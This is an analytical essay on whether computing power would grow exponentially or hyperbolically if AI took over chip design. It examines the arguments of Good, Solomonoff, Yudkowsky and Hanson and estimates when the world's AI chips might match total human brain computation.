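# Exponential or hyperbolic growth in computing power after machines reach human level

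## Computing power, doubling times and the two curves

Computing power is the amount of calculation that machines can do in a given time. It has grown roughly exponentially for decades, doubling at roughly regular intervals, with people designing the machines. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers traces two arguments that this pattern would change once machines did the designing. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design a better machine than humans can, and that its successor could do the same again. He called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff made a narrower argument about hardware, in which faster machines finish designing their successors sooner.

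The dispute is about whether the doubling time of computing power, the time it takes to double, would stay constant or shrink with every doubling if machines took over the design of machines. If automated designers cut the doubling time once, from two years to ten weeks, and it then stayed at ten weeks, growth would be about ten times faster but still exponential. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that even a plain tenfold speed-up of AI research would bring a decade of human-paced progress every year, without changing the shape of the curve.

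### Exponential, hyperbolic and double-exponential growth

The growth rate of a quantity is its proportional increase per unit of time. Growth is exponential when that rate is constant, in which case the doubling time can be calculated from the growth rate and vice versa. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the examples of a savings account that pays 1% a year, which doubles in about 70 years, and an economy that grows by 3% a year, which doubles in about 23. A doubling time of two years corresponds to growth of about 41% a year. Exponential growth can be slow, and Felten points out that people with such a savings account don't experience a wealth explosion.

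The table compares a quantity that doubles every two years with one whose first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on.

| Doublings so far | Size | Time taken, constant doubling time | Time taken, halving doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 4 | 4 years | 3 years |
| 3 | 8 | 6 years | 3.5 years |
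| 4 | 16 | 8 years | 3.75 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 years | 4 years less a day and a half |
| 20 | about 1 million | 40 years | 4 years less two minutes |

The two are level at the first doubling. The last column never exceeds four years, because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to 4. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as a power of the quantity and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, called the blow-up date. In the table the power is one, so doubling the quantity doubles the growth rate.

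Double-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, lies between exponential and hyperbolic growth. Take a quantity that starts at 2 and squares itself every two years, going to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. It doubles once in the first two years, twice in the next two, then four times, then eight. Its doubling time shrinks towards zero, as in hyperbolic growth, but it halves every two years rather than with every doubling. The quantity therefore stays finite at every date, although after forty years it has about 315,000 digits.

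A shrinking doubling time rules out exponential growth but does not establish hyperbolic growth. Ord's example is a measure of AI ability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, the measure would eventually exceed any exponential but would never reach infinity in finite time. A reader of the economics-inspired literature might still mistake this pattern for hyperbolic growth.

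Felten thinks that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objected in the comments under Felten's post that almost every measure of human output has done so over the long run. In his round numbers, population growth rose from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then to 0.1% and then to 1%, which shortened the doubling time from about 70,000 years to 70. Christiano seems to be right. Ord cites work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the growth rate of population was roughly proportional to its size, which is the hyperbolic pattern. This is a precedent for the hyperbolic curve, though a population of farmers is very different from a chip industry, and Christiano himself adds that growth rates cannot keep rising indefinitely.

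### What "computing power" can mean

People use the phrase for several quantities that have grown at quite different speeds.

One measure of computing power is the number of transistors on a chip. Transistors are the tiny switches from which engineers build circuits. More of them usually make a chip faster, but not in fixed proportion to their number. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, estimates that the performance of AI chips has grown 36% a year, counting operations on 16-bit numbers. He attributes this to rising transistor counts, better manufacturing and designs specialised for AI work. Even the speed of one processor is ambiguous, because a chip can do more operations per second by running more of them in parallel, without finishing any single sequence of steps sooner.

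Price-performance is the number of operations per second that one dollar buys. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, a doubling time of 1.7 years. Price-performance was nearly flat until the middle of 2024 and then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. Performance per dollar can rise much less than performance per chip. Nvidia's GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the P100 of 2016, but it costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so the gain per dollar is about 37-fold. These figures are based on the peak speeds in specification sheets, and chips may run considerably slower in actual use. They also exclude the costs of electricity, cooling and infrastructure, as does the similar series in Our World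 in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025).

The world's AI chips had a total computing power equivalent to more than 15 million H100s in January 2026, according to an Epoch AI count reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a common unit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that this stock tripled during 2025. The yearly or quarterly additions to the stock have their own doubling time, which is nine months according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

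The stock tripled in a year, even though price-performance takes 1.7 years to double, because buyers spent more. The spending that Epoch AI lists for each quarter adds up to about $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 and about $60 billion at the end of 2025, a roughly sixteenfold rise. Performance per dollar rose two and a half times over the same period. The growth in AI computing over those years therefore came mostly from larger budgets, which cannot keep growing sixteenfold every three years for very long.

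Effective compute is hardware computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. If programmers find a way to get the same result from half the operations, effective compute doubles without any new chips. Software efficiency is hard to measure. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a modelling study from the research group Forethought, assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more computing and half from better software. Some evidence suggests that raw operation counts miss a lot. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year in which the underlying computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

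A claim about one of these quantities therefore need not hold for another. Transistor counts could stall while the stock of chips kept tripling, since factories can make more of the same chip. Effective compute could in principle grow hyperbolically on a fixed set of chips, if researchers made algorithms more efficient quickly enough. Solomonoff's argument is about how fast the designers think, which does not change just because chips become more numerous or cheaper.

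### Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It grew out of *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), which Gordon Moore wrote as research director of Fairchild Semiconductor, before he co-founded Intel. Moore reasoned that putting more components on one chip makes each of them cheaper, until so many chips come out faulty that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cheapest number was about 50 components per chip. Moore saw that this number had roughly doubled every year and projected 65,000 for 1975. He later recalled that he had "blindly extrapolated" the trend, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (2015).

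The projection held up well, and ten years later Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the gain down by source. Complexity had increased about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for another factor of about 32. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverness, meaning better circuits and devices that wasted less of the surface. He thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four, so he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

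Writers often stretch the law to cover computing per dollar, or speed. Felten gives it as a doubling of "speed and capacity" every 18 months. This looseness matters because over fifty years, doubling every 18 months produces a nearly ten-billion-fold gain, about 250 times the gain of about 34-million-fold from doubling every two years.

Physics limits how small a transistor can get, but how fast the industry approaches that limit depends on how much work people put in and what they get for it. Moore wrote in 1965 that better manufacturing yields required only engineering effort, not fundamental research, and in 1975 that defects would keep falling for as long as it was worth somebody's money to reduce them. The Computer History Museum describes his prediction as a self-fulfilling prophecy that became one of the industry's driving principles. Because the trend depends on this work, nobody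 can count on it to continue by itself, and it makes sense to ask what would happen if machines did the work.

### Faster minds, better minds and more of them

A human-level machine here means one that can do the work of a human researcher or engineer. This definition is stricter than that of Chalmers, who counts any system at least as intelligent as an average human, because an average human cannot design a processor.

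Machines of this kind could outdo the human workforce in more than one way. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes his three types of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and is especially good at jobs that split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. Chalmers also distinguishes speed from intelligence. He does not count a mind that merely runs faster as more intelligent, and he notes that in principle either speed or intelligence could explode without the other.

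The Forethought study's definition of an automated researcher separates number from speed. In it, AI replaces each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems that each think 30 times as fast. This gives 900 times as much thinking, none of it beyond the ability of the person replaced. The number alone could be very large. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that if AI models could do the work of a mid-level engineer, existing data centres could run the equivalent of millions of them, compared with the probably fewer than 10,000 people who now work on frontier AI.

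The most direct use of more chips is to run more copies of an AI. Faster chips can mean faster minds, though Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who argue that an intelligence explosion is likely once human-level AI exists, do not assume that even this is true. Extra computing can also be used to run a larger mind, which Eliezer Yudkowsky lists as an option alongside faster brains and better designs. Ord describes models that combine copies and speed into one quantity, total AI labour, which is the available computing multiplied by the AI's efficiency. Combining them is a problem because copies and speed have different limits. A thousand researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and have to coordinate, which the models allow for by assuming that twice the researchers produce less than twice the progress. One researcher who thinks a thousand times faster has nobody to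 coordinate with, but may spend nearly all of the time waiting for a factory.

### Short of infinity

Real computing power will not follow a hyperbolic formula to infinity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes the quantity in the model will really become infinite. Chalmers says that known physics forbids it, but that human thinking is probably nowhere near the physical limit, so an explosion could remain finite and still go far beyond human level. Felten, a sceptic about the whole idea, also sees no theoretical basis for a literal singularity. The remaining disagreement is over how fast growth becomes before something stops it, and how much computing power there is by then.

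Ord guesses that the time needed for one round of improvement will hit a floor. If each round still multiplies ability by the same factor, growth then becomes exponential again, but at a faster rate. The last column of the table shows this case, assuming that no doubling can take less than three months. The first four doublings go as before and take 3.75 years, and from then on the doubling time is constant. After two more years, the quantity is 4,096 times its starting size. A quantity that doubles every two years grows about sevenfold over the same 5.75 years.

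## The argument that faster designers shorten each doubling

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued for an intelligence explosion on the grounds that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpasses people in all such activities also surpasses them at design. Most of the paper presents a theory of how the brain handles meaning and recall, which he thought engineers would need to understand before they could build the machine.

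Chalmers concludes that if every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines. But intelligence need not rise far or quickly along that sequence. Suppose the second machine is 10% more intelligent than the first, the third is 5% more intelligent than the second, the fourth is 2.5% more intelligent than the third, and so on. Every machine is more intelligent than its designer, yet none is 22% more intelligent than the first. Alternatively, the gains might stay the same size while each machine takes longer to design than the last. Good's argument includes no dates or durations, so it cannot by itself show that doubling times shrink.

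### Machines that join the research community

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) described a series of milestones, including a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics and science. He thought that at most several thousand people were responsible for progress in computer science, and that ten thousand copies of the machine would roughly match them. He expected making the copies to take not much more than ten years. Training the first machine would be very expensive, but engineers could cheaply transfer its memory to the next one, and the cost of hardware was halving every four years or so.

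Solomonoff then assumed that once there were as many machine researchers as human ones, the cost of computing would halve in two years instead of four. He wrote the idea as two equations:

dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

Here c is the size of the research community, people and machines together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start, when all the researchers are human. R is the rate of spending on machine researchers, in units where R = 1 would buy, in one year at the starting price, machines equal to the whole human community. In the first equation, the same spending adds more researchers when computing is cheaper. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set A to 0.1733, which makes x double every four years if the community never grows.

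Combining the two equations eliminates x:

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

When c is large, the c² term dominates. The community's percentage growth rate is then proportional to its size. This is hyperbolic growth, and c reaches infinity at a finite date for any spending above zero. Solomonoff called this date the "infinity point" and put it 4.62 years after the start for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. (Solving the equation exactly gives about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4.) Cutting spending from R = 1 to R = 0.01 therefore delays the infinity point by only about 17 years.

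He guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion. If their price halved every four years, it would fall about a thousandfold in forty years, to $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would make R 0.1 and put the infinity point about eleven years later, around 2036.

Most of the growth in this example comes at the end. The research community takes 5.3 years to double and 9.8 years to reach ten times its original size. It then grows to a hundred times its original size in roughly one more year, and from there to infinity in the last six weeks.

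Solomonoff did not believe the prediction for the last six weeks. He wrote that infinities in science usually indicate that the equations no longer hold, and he thought the most doubtful assumption was that costs would keep falling exponentially. They had done so until then only because engineers kept introducing radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He expected foreseeable technologies to bring several more orders of magnitude, but beyond that he had only "a faith based on performance of the past". He therefore claimed only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years.

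This claim is stronger than it looks, because Solomonoff's factor of a hundred requires his equations to hold almost all the way to the infinity point. By the time the community in the equations is a hundred times its original size, computing per dollar has risen almost 9,000-fold and its doubling time has fallen to about two weeks, which is less time than a factory needs to make a single chip.

Solomonoff's equations describe how many designers a given budget can buy, although later writers, including Chalmers, present his argument as one about the designers' speed. Cheaper computing buys more machine researchers, who make computing cheaper still, and no individual machine has to think faster than the one before. The argument therefore works only if research speeds up in proportion to the number of researchers. In an afterthought, Solomonoff suggested that a machine with n times the capacity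 of a human should be much more than n times as productive, because its parts can share everything they contain, whereas two scientists can only talk to each other. He gave no evidence for the size of this effect. He also admitted that his price for a human-equivalent machine might be three to ten times too low, and thought the two corrections would partly cancel.

### Designers who run on the hardware they improve

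According to Chalmers, academics took little notice of Good's article, and most of the later discussion took place in Internet forums and popular media. In November 1996, Yudkowsky (1996) posted a four-line argument called "recursive Moore's Law" to the Extropians list, an email forum for people who hoped that technology would radically change human life. Two days later, he announced an essay called "Staring into the Singularity", which contained a longer version. One of the essay's several editions, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (2001), opens with a question: if computing speeds double every two years, what happens when AIs do the research?

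The argument has three premises:

1. Doubling the speed of computers takes two years of work, and this is true of every doubling.
2. The two years are years of the designers' own time. Designers who think twice as fast need only one calendar year.
3. The designers run on the hardware that they improve, so whenever its speed doubles, theirs does too.

Once machines match human computer researchers, the doublings follow the halving column of the earlier table: two years, one year, six months and so on. The total time, S, can be found without adding up the terms. After the first two years, the designers still have an endless series of doublings ahead, but they now work twice as fast, so the remaining series takes S/2. Therefore S = 2 + S/2, which gives S = 4 years.

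This argument has no equivalent of Solomonoff's budget and doesn't account for the number of designers, so it leaves out a step. It takes an entire industry to double computing power in two years, so the four years can begin only when there are enough machines to replace the industry's researchers, not when the first machine can do an engineer's job. In Solomonoff's scheme, the time between the two is about ten years.

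The designers would not notice any acceleration. Each doubling would still take them two years of their own time, so for them the series would never end, although it would end after four years on the calendar outside. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter makes a similar point in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), a response to Chalmers. If everything in a simulated world speeds up by the same factor, the inhabitants cannot tell, because their thoughts speed up along with their clocks. If they looked out at our world, they would see it slowing down. After ten doublings, a three-month wait for a factory would seem to the designers to last 256 years.

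A faster designer is not necessarily more intelligent, so Chalmers also considers a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion together. In his hypothetical case, a machine can build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent in two years of its own time, and every successor can do the same. Each generation would take half as long as the last, so speed and intelligence would both pass every finite level within four years. After ten generations the machines would be 1,024 times as fast and about 2.6 times as intelligent, though it is unclear what the second figure would mean. Chalmers uses "singularity" to mean only Good's recursion, with or without a speed explosion or a divergence to infinity.

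### Whether each doubling takes the same work

The economist Robin Hanson had already objected on the list that smarter beings might take longer to improve themselves, if the task gets harder quickly enough as they get smarter. Yudkowsky answered with recursive Moore's law. He claimed that designers who keep getting faster can overcome any growth in the task's difficulty without getting smarter.

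Hanson (1996) briefly objected the next day that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument that computer power doubles every two subjective years.

The objection about smartness is a bigger problem for Solomonoff than for Yudkowsky. Solomonoff measures the research community by its computing capacity, so his argument requires more computing to produce more research. Yudkowsky starts with machines that already match human researchers and only makes them faster. But anyone who wants intelligence to grow as well, as in Chalmers's combination, has to say how much the extra computing increases it. Felten gives the example of computer chess, where program ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years while both computing capacity and the performance of the algorithms grew exponentially. This example is weaker than it seems, because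 a lead of 100 rating points means an expected score of 64% at any level of play, so each further 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about the same factor. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in odds, and whether the programs improved slowly or quickly depends on the unit.

The argument depends on how the number of subjective years needed for each doubling changes. If each doubling takes 50% more work than the one before, the calendar times are 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, for a total of eight years instead of four. Growth is still hyperbolic. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, the extra work cancels the extra speed. The doubling time then stays at two years, and growth is exponential, as it was under human designers. If the work more than doubles each time, progress slows.

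Yudkowsky's claim that fast designers can outrun any task is therefore circular, because designing the next processor is one of those tasks and he assumed that it never gets harder.

The subject came up again in September 1998, in a debate about the ideas of the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. Vinge had argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that machines of greater than human intelligence would create still more intelligent ones, on "a still-shorter time scale". Hanson later collected some of the messages in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998). In one of them, Hal Finney suggested that problem-solving ability might grow in line with the total computing power of people and machines. Hanson answered that even if this were true, and computing kept growing at its present rate after it came to dominate the economy, the economy might double every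 two years. That would be extraordinarily fast, but the doubling time would be constant. It shrinks only if more computing also raises the rate at which computing improves.

Yudkowsky's essay claims that faster designers would shorten each doubling, and Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, called this the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. He was unsure whose computing power was supposed to determine the rate of improvement. If it was all of humanity's, hardware should have improved throughout history as the population grew, but for most of that time it did not improve at all. If it was only that of hardware researchers, doubling times should have fallen as their number rose. Hanson thought doubling times had not fallen in proportion over the previous half century, and asked whether anyone had figures. He also doubted that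 large numbers of researchers could have much improved the calculating machines of 1700, or that doubling the number of researchers the following year would halve the doubling time.

Economists have since collected figures on chip research that support Hanson's objection. The objection directly contradicts Solomonoff's second equation, in which twice the researchers make computing improve twice as fast. The figures are less direct evidence against Yudkowsky, whose designers get faster rather than more numerous and so avoid duplicating work. But if more people were needed because the problems had become harder, faster designers would face those problems too.

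### Computers that already help to design computers

Damien Sullivan (1998) raised a different problem later the same day. Yudkowsky had written that "constant, unenhanced minds" produced the existing rate of progress, but Sullivan pointed out that engineers use each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next. He doubted that people could design current chips in two years without the previous generation, and thought they might not manage it at all. Engineers had already handed some of the remembering to paper and some of the testing of ideas to computers, which left them free to come up with more ideas. The next step would be for machines to come up with ideas too. Sullivan saw no reason why this should make growth explosive rather than exponential.

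A good objection to this argument is that better computers have helped design better computers for decades, and the doubling time stayed roughly constant over that time.

Yudkowsky's best answer came ten years later in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), which asked what would happen if Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998, or received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes that hid their design. He expected little change, perhaps a doubling time of 19 months or 17 months instead of 18, because computing power is not what holds the engineers back. If he is right, the present feedback is weak because people still do the thinking, and it would become much stronger once the thinking ran on the chips. The figures are guesses, as Yudkowsky admitted when he wrote that he did not work at Intel. They also create a problem for his argument, because if faster computers have hardly sped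 up chip design so far, the history of Moore's law contains no example of the strong feedback that the argument needs.

In his reply, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that the passage illustrated positive feedback and was not a technical argument for explosive growth. He said that recursive Moore's law was not plausible as an actual scenario, and that nothing justified assuming that the doubling time would continue for ever or that AIs would have exactly the same abilities as human researchers. But he called it a "least-case argument", because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any increase in intelligence. He himself expected a far more extreme outcome, with a singularity between one hour and one year after the first machine with superhuman scientific ability.

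Hanson did not accept this. He said the passage was by far the most technical argument about timing he had found on Yudkowsky's pages, and the objections suggested that it might be much too optimistic. If Yudkowsky wanted people to treat it as a lower bound on future growth, he had to defend it. Hanson was right. A scenario that leaves out some sources of speed is a lower bound only if it leaves out no important obstacles, and Yudkowsky had left out any rise in difficulty and any delay other than the designers' thinking time. The exchange dates from early in Yudkowsky's career, and *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* describes everything he wrote about AI before 2006 as obsolete.

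### The premises that need evidence

Nobody on the list disputed Yudkowsky's arithmetic. His series describes real computers only if several claims about research and industry are true:

- The work needed for a doubling must grow less than twofold from one doubling to the next. The effort that went into past improvements in chips is the obvious evidence.
- More computing must produce more research. For Yudkowsky this means that human-level designers really do think faster on faster chips. For Solomonoff it means that a larger number of machines makes computing improve proportionally faster.
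- There must be enough machine designers to do the work of a whole industry, at a price that somebody will pay.
- Design must remain the slow part, because time in the factory puts a floor under the doubling time.
- The hardware must have enough doublings left in it before it reaches physical limits.

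## What processing power per person implies

Solomonoff's and Yudkowsky's arguments both depend on there being enough machines to do the work of a whole research community. Comparing the computing power of all the world's machines with that of all its brains gives a rough guess of when there might be enough. Yudkowsky made a simple version of this calculation in a 1996 essay, and Hanson quoted it in his 1998 criticism. Yudkowsky multiplied the operations per second of one brain by the number of people to get the planet's thinking power, ignoring machines because their share was still tiny. At the old rate of progress, he expected computers to match humans around 2035. The total would then be the number of people plus the number of computers, and ten years later people would be "a vanishing quantity in the equation".

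Suppose there are N people, each brain performs B operations per second, and all machines together perform M. The planet's total is then NB + M. Processing power per person is M/N, each person's share if machine computing were divided equally. Parity is when M/N equals B, meaning machines have as much computing power as all human brains together.

Yudkowsky's ten years fit a doubling time of two years. Machines' computing power would double five times in the decade after parity, reaching 32 times that of all human brains and leaving people with about 3% of the total. His starting date is less clear, because parity requires one human-equivalent computer for every person alive, not just a single such computer.

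Finney compared the same two totals in the Vinge debate of September 1998. He expected machine computing to grow with both Moore's law and the economy, and to overtake human brainpower within a few decades. He suggested that problem-solving ability would grow along with it, which assumed that computers would also have methods as good as people's. Hanson had objected that processors had become far faster over the previous century without much effect on the rate of progress. Finney answered that the world might still have too little computing power to make a difference.

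The arithmetic supports Finney. If machine computing power doubles every two years, the combined power of brains and machines rises from 1.03 to 2 times human brainpower in the ten years before parity, and from 2 to 33 times in the ten years after. While machines are still far below parity, their computing power could grow exponentially for decades and barely change the total.

But the total doesn't grow hyperbolically after parity either. In successive two-year periods it grows by 50%, 67%, 80% and 89%, and the rate then levels off just below 100%, which is the growth rate of the machines. This is why Hanson's reply gives a constant two-year doubling time, which he thought might be too slow for what Vinge had in mind. Finney also expected laboratories to produce ideas far faster than society could adopt them. Hanson thought this was nothing new, since there had always been many more ideas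 than people could put into practice.

### How much computing a brain does

The calculation needs a value for B, and the estimates differ by a factor of ten thousand or more.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) estimated the human brain's processing power at roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses (junctions between neurons) per neuron, 100 signals per second at each synapse and 5 bits per signal. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, since large groups of neurons often fire together and carry the same information.

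The roboticist Hans Moravec based his estimate of the brain's processing power on the retina, whose function programmers can partly reproduce. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he estimated that the retina detects a million edges and movements ten times per second, and that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina would therefore take a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

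The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a figure in between. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimated that simulating a brain takes 10¹⁶ calculations per second if the simulation only has to reproduce what each region does, and 10¹⁹ if it has to reproduce the behaviour of every neuron and connection. He used the lower figure and rounded the population up to ten billion, which gave 10²⁶ for humanity. He expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of one brain around 2023 and of all humanity around 2049.

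The first of those dates has passed. Epoch AI lists the H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, at $25,000. At that price, $1,000 bought about 8 × 10¹³ operations per second, less than a hundredth of what Kurzweil expected. Gaming cards were cheaper per operation, but by less than a factor of 100.

The most thorough estimate is that of the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, counts in floating-point operations, which are calculations on numbers with a fractional part. His mechanistic method starts, like Bostrom's, from the signals that cross synapses:

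- The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals per second on average, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second.
- Reproducing the effect of one signal takes between 1 and 100 operations.
- The brain therefore needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

Carlsmith argues that this range allows for learning and that the brain's other kinds of signalling would add little. Most of his range lies below Bostrom's figure because he uses a firing rate at most a hundredth of Bostrom's.

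Carlsmith gives less weight to methods like Moravec's. Nobody knows how much computing it would take to reproduce everything the retina or the visual cortex does, and the rest of the brain may work differently. Some recent models of retinal neurons also point to higher numbers, although he treats them as weak evidence. He concludes that 10¹⁵ operations per second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software.

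### The sum for 2026

In a 2011 article in *Science*, Martin Hilbert and Priscila López estimated that the capacity of the world's general-purpose computers grew by 58% a year from 1986 to 2007, when it reached 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second. Allowing for population growth, computing per person doubled about every year and a half and reached roughly a billion instructions per second, about a millionth of Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second for a human brain.

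AI chips now provide far more than this. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 12 million H100s by the middle of 2025. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, gives the growth in computing capacity as 2.6-fold, and according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the estimate, the year in question ended with the second quarter of 2026. The rest is arithmetic:

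1. The stock in mid-2026 was 12 million × 2.6, or about 31 million H100-equivalents.
2. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so the whole stock can perform about 6.2 × 10²².
3. Divided among 8.3 billion people, this is 7.4 × 10¹² per person.
4. A brain at 10¹⁵ has about 134 times as much, which is a gap of seven doublings.

The world's AI chips therefore have the raw computing power of about 62 million human brains, or 0.7% of humanity's total. Since 2007, computing power per person has risen nearly 8,000-fold, doubling about every 18 months. The comparison with 2007 is rough, because Hilbert and López counted ordinary computers and Epoch AI counts AI chips, but it shows no sign of long-run acceleration.

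The recent pace is faster. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, report that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the stock will too. The table shows when parity would come at this pace and at the slower pace of price-performance growth.

| Operations per second of one brain | Doublings needed from mid-2026 | Parity if the stock doubles every 9 months | Parity if it doubles every 1.7 years |
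|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (Carlsmith's low end) | 0.4 | 2026 | 2027 |
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | 3.7 | 2029 | 2032 |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's central figure) | 7.1 | 2031 | 2038 |
| 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil) | 10.4 | 2034 | 2044 |
| 10¹⁷ (Bostrom's high estimate) | 13.7 | 2036 | 2049 |

A hundredfold change in the brain estimate adds or removes 6.6 doublings, which moves the date by five years at the fast pace and eleven at the slow one. Errors in the chip count matter much less. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% intervals that mostly extend about 1.5-fold in either direction, and an error of that size in the total would move the fast dates by about five months. Newly sold chips also take weeks or months to install. Using peak speeds is a bigger problem because chips rarely reach them, but real speeds of a quarter of the peak would delay parity by only two doublings.

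I would not take the fast column as a forecast. Since a dollar buys about 49% more performance each year, growing the stock 2.5-fold a year means raising spending by about 68% a year. Epoch AI puts spending on AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. That spending would have to be about fifteen times as large by the end of 2031. Epoch AI doubts that computing can keep growing at recent rates for long unless AI dramatically accelerates economic growth. The fast dates may therefore depend on the speed-up that parity is supposed to explain. Parity at 10¹⁵ would take the equivalent of about four billion H100s. At 700 watts each, they would draw about 3 terawatts, not far below the world's average electricity output, so chips would also have to become more efficient.

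### What parity would change

As long as people do the research, population limits how much can be done. The number of researchers can grow faster than the population for a while, as more people go to university or change careers, but not forever. World population grows by less than 1% a year, and at that rate would take about 80 years to double. If machines could do the same work, research input would grow with the stock of computing, which doubles every year or two.

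If machines did as much research as people at parity, total research input would only double, and Hanson doubted that twice as many researchers would halve the doubling time of hardware. The larger changes would come afterwards, since ten years of growth at 2.5-fold a year would multiply machine research input by nearly 10,000. No increase in the number of human researchers could do that.

This would speed up progress even if nothing fed back into the growth of computing. Suppose the stock doubles every year only because companies keep buying chips, and every doubling of research input eventually produces one doubling of price-performance. Price-performance would then also double every year, which is faster than today but still exponential.

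Growth becomes hyperbolic only if the results of research increase research input enough to shorten the next doubling. Cheaper computing buys more machine researchers, as in Solomonoff's scheme, but each doubling must still take less than twice as much research as the last, which is the condition from Yudkowsky's shrinking series. We can't tell whether this condition holds by adding up operations per second.

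Yudkowsky later put the question in these terms himself in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He identifies the key issue as the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking comes from more computing or better algorithms, and how much that thinking then adds to the size, speed or design of minds.

### What the sum leaves out

Sullivan had a more basic objection to comparing total computing with total human thought. He said that most human thinking goes into activities such as seeing, hearing, understanding speech, handling office politics and throwing paper into a wastebasket, and very little goes into designing computers. Hanson asked why, if all of humanity's computation counted, the brains of animals did not. This is a good question, because animal brains also perform a great many operations per second without contributing to chip design.

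Sullivan suggested comparing the thought an Intel engineer can devote to chip design with the power of the chips the engineer uses. He didn't know how to estimate this, but a crude estimate is possible. Bostrom wrote in the late 1990s that a new chip took about 400 engineers, and that the fastest supercomputer performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Dividing that supercomputer among one design team would have given each engineer about 4 × 10⁹ operations per second, or four millionths of a brain's processing power if a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second.

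The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Even a thousandth of it, shared among 400 engineers, would give each the equivalent of seven brains. The two figures count different kinds of operation, and designing a modern chip may take far more than 400 people. But a design team with a few thousand AI chips could easily be past parity while the world as a whole is at 0.7%.

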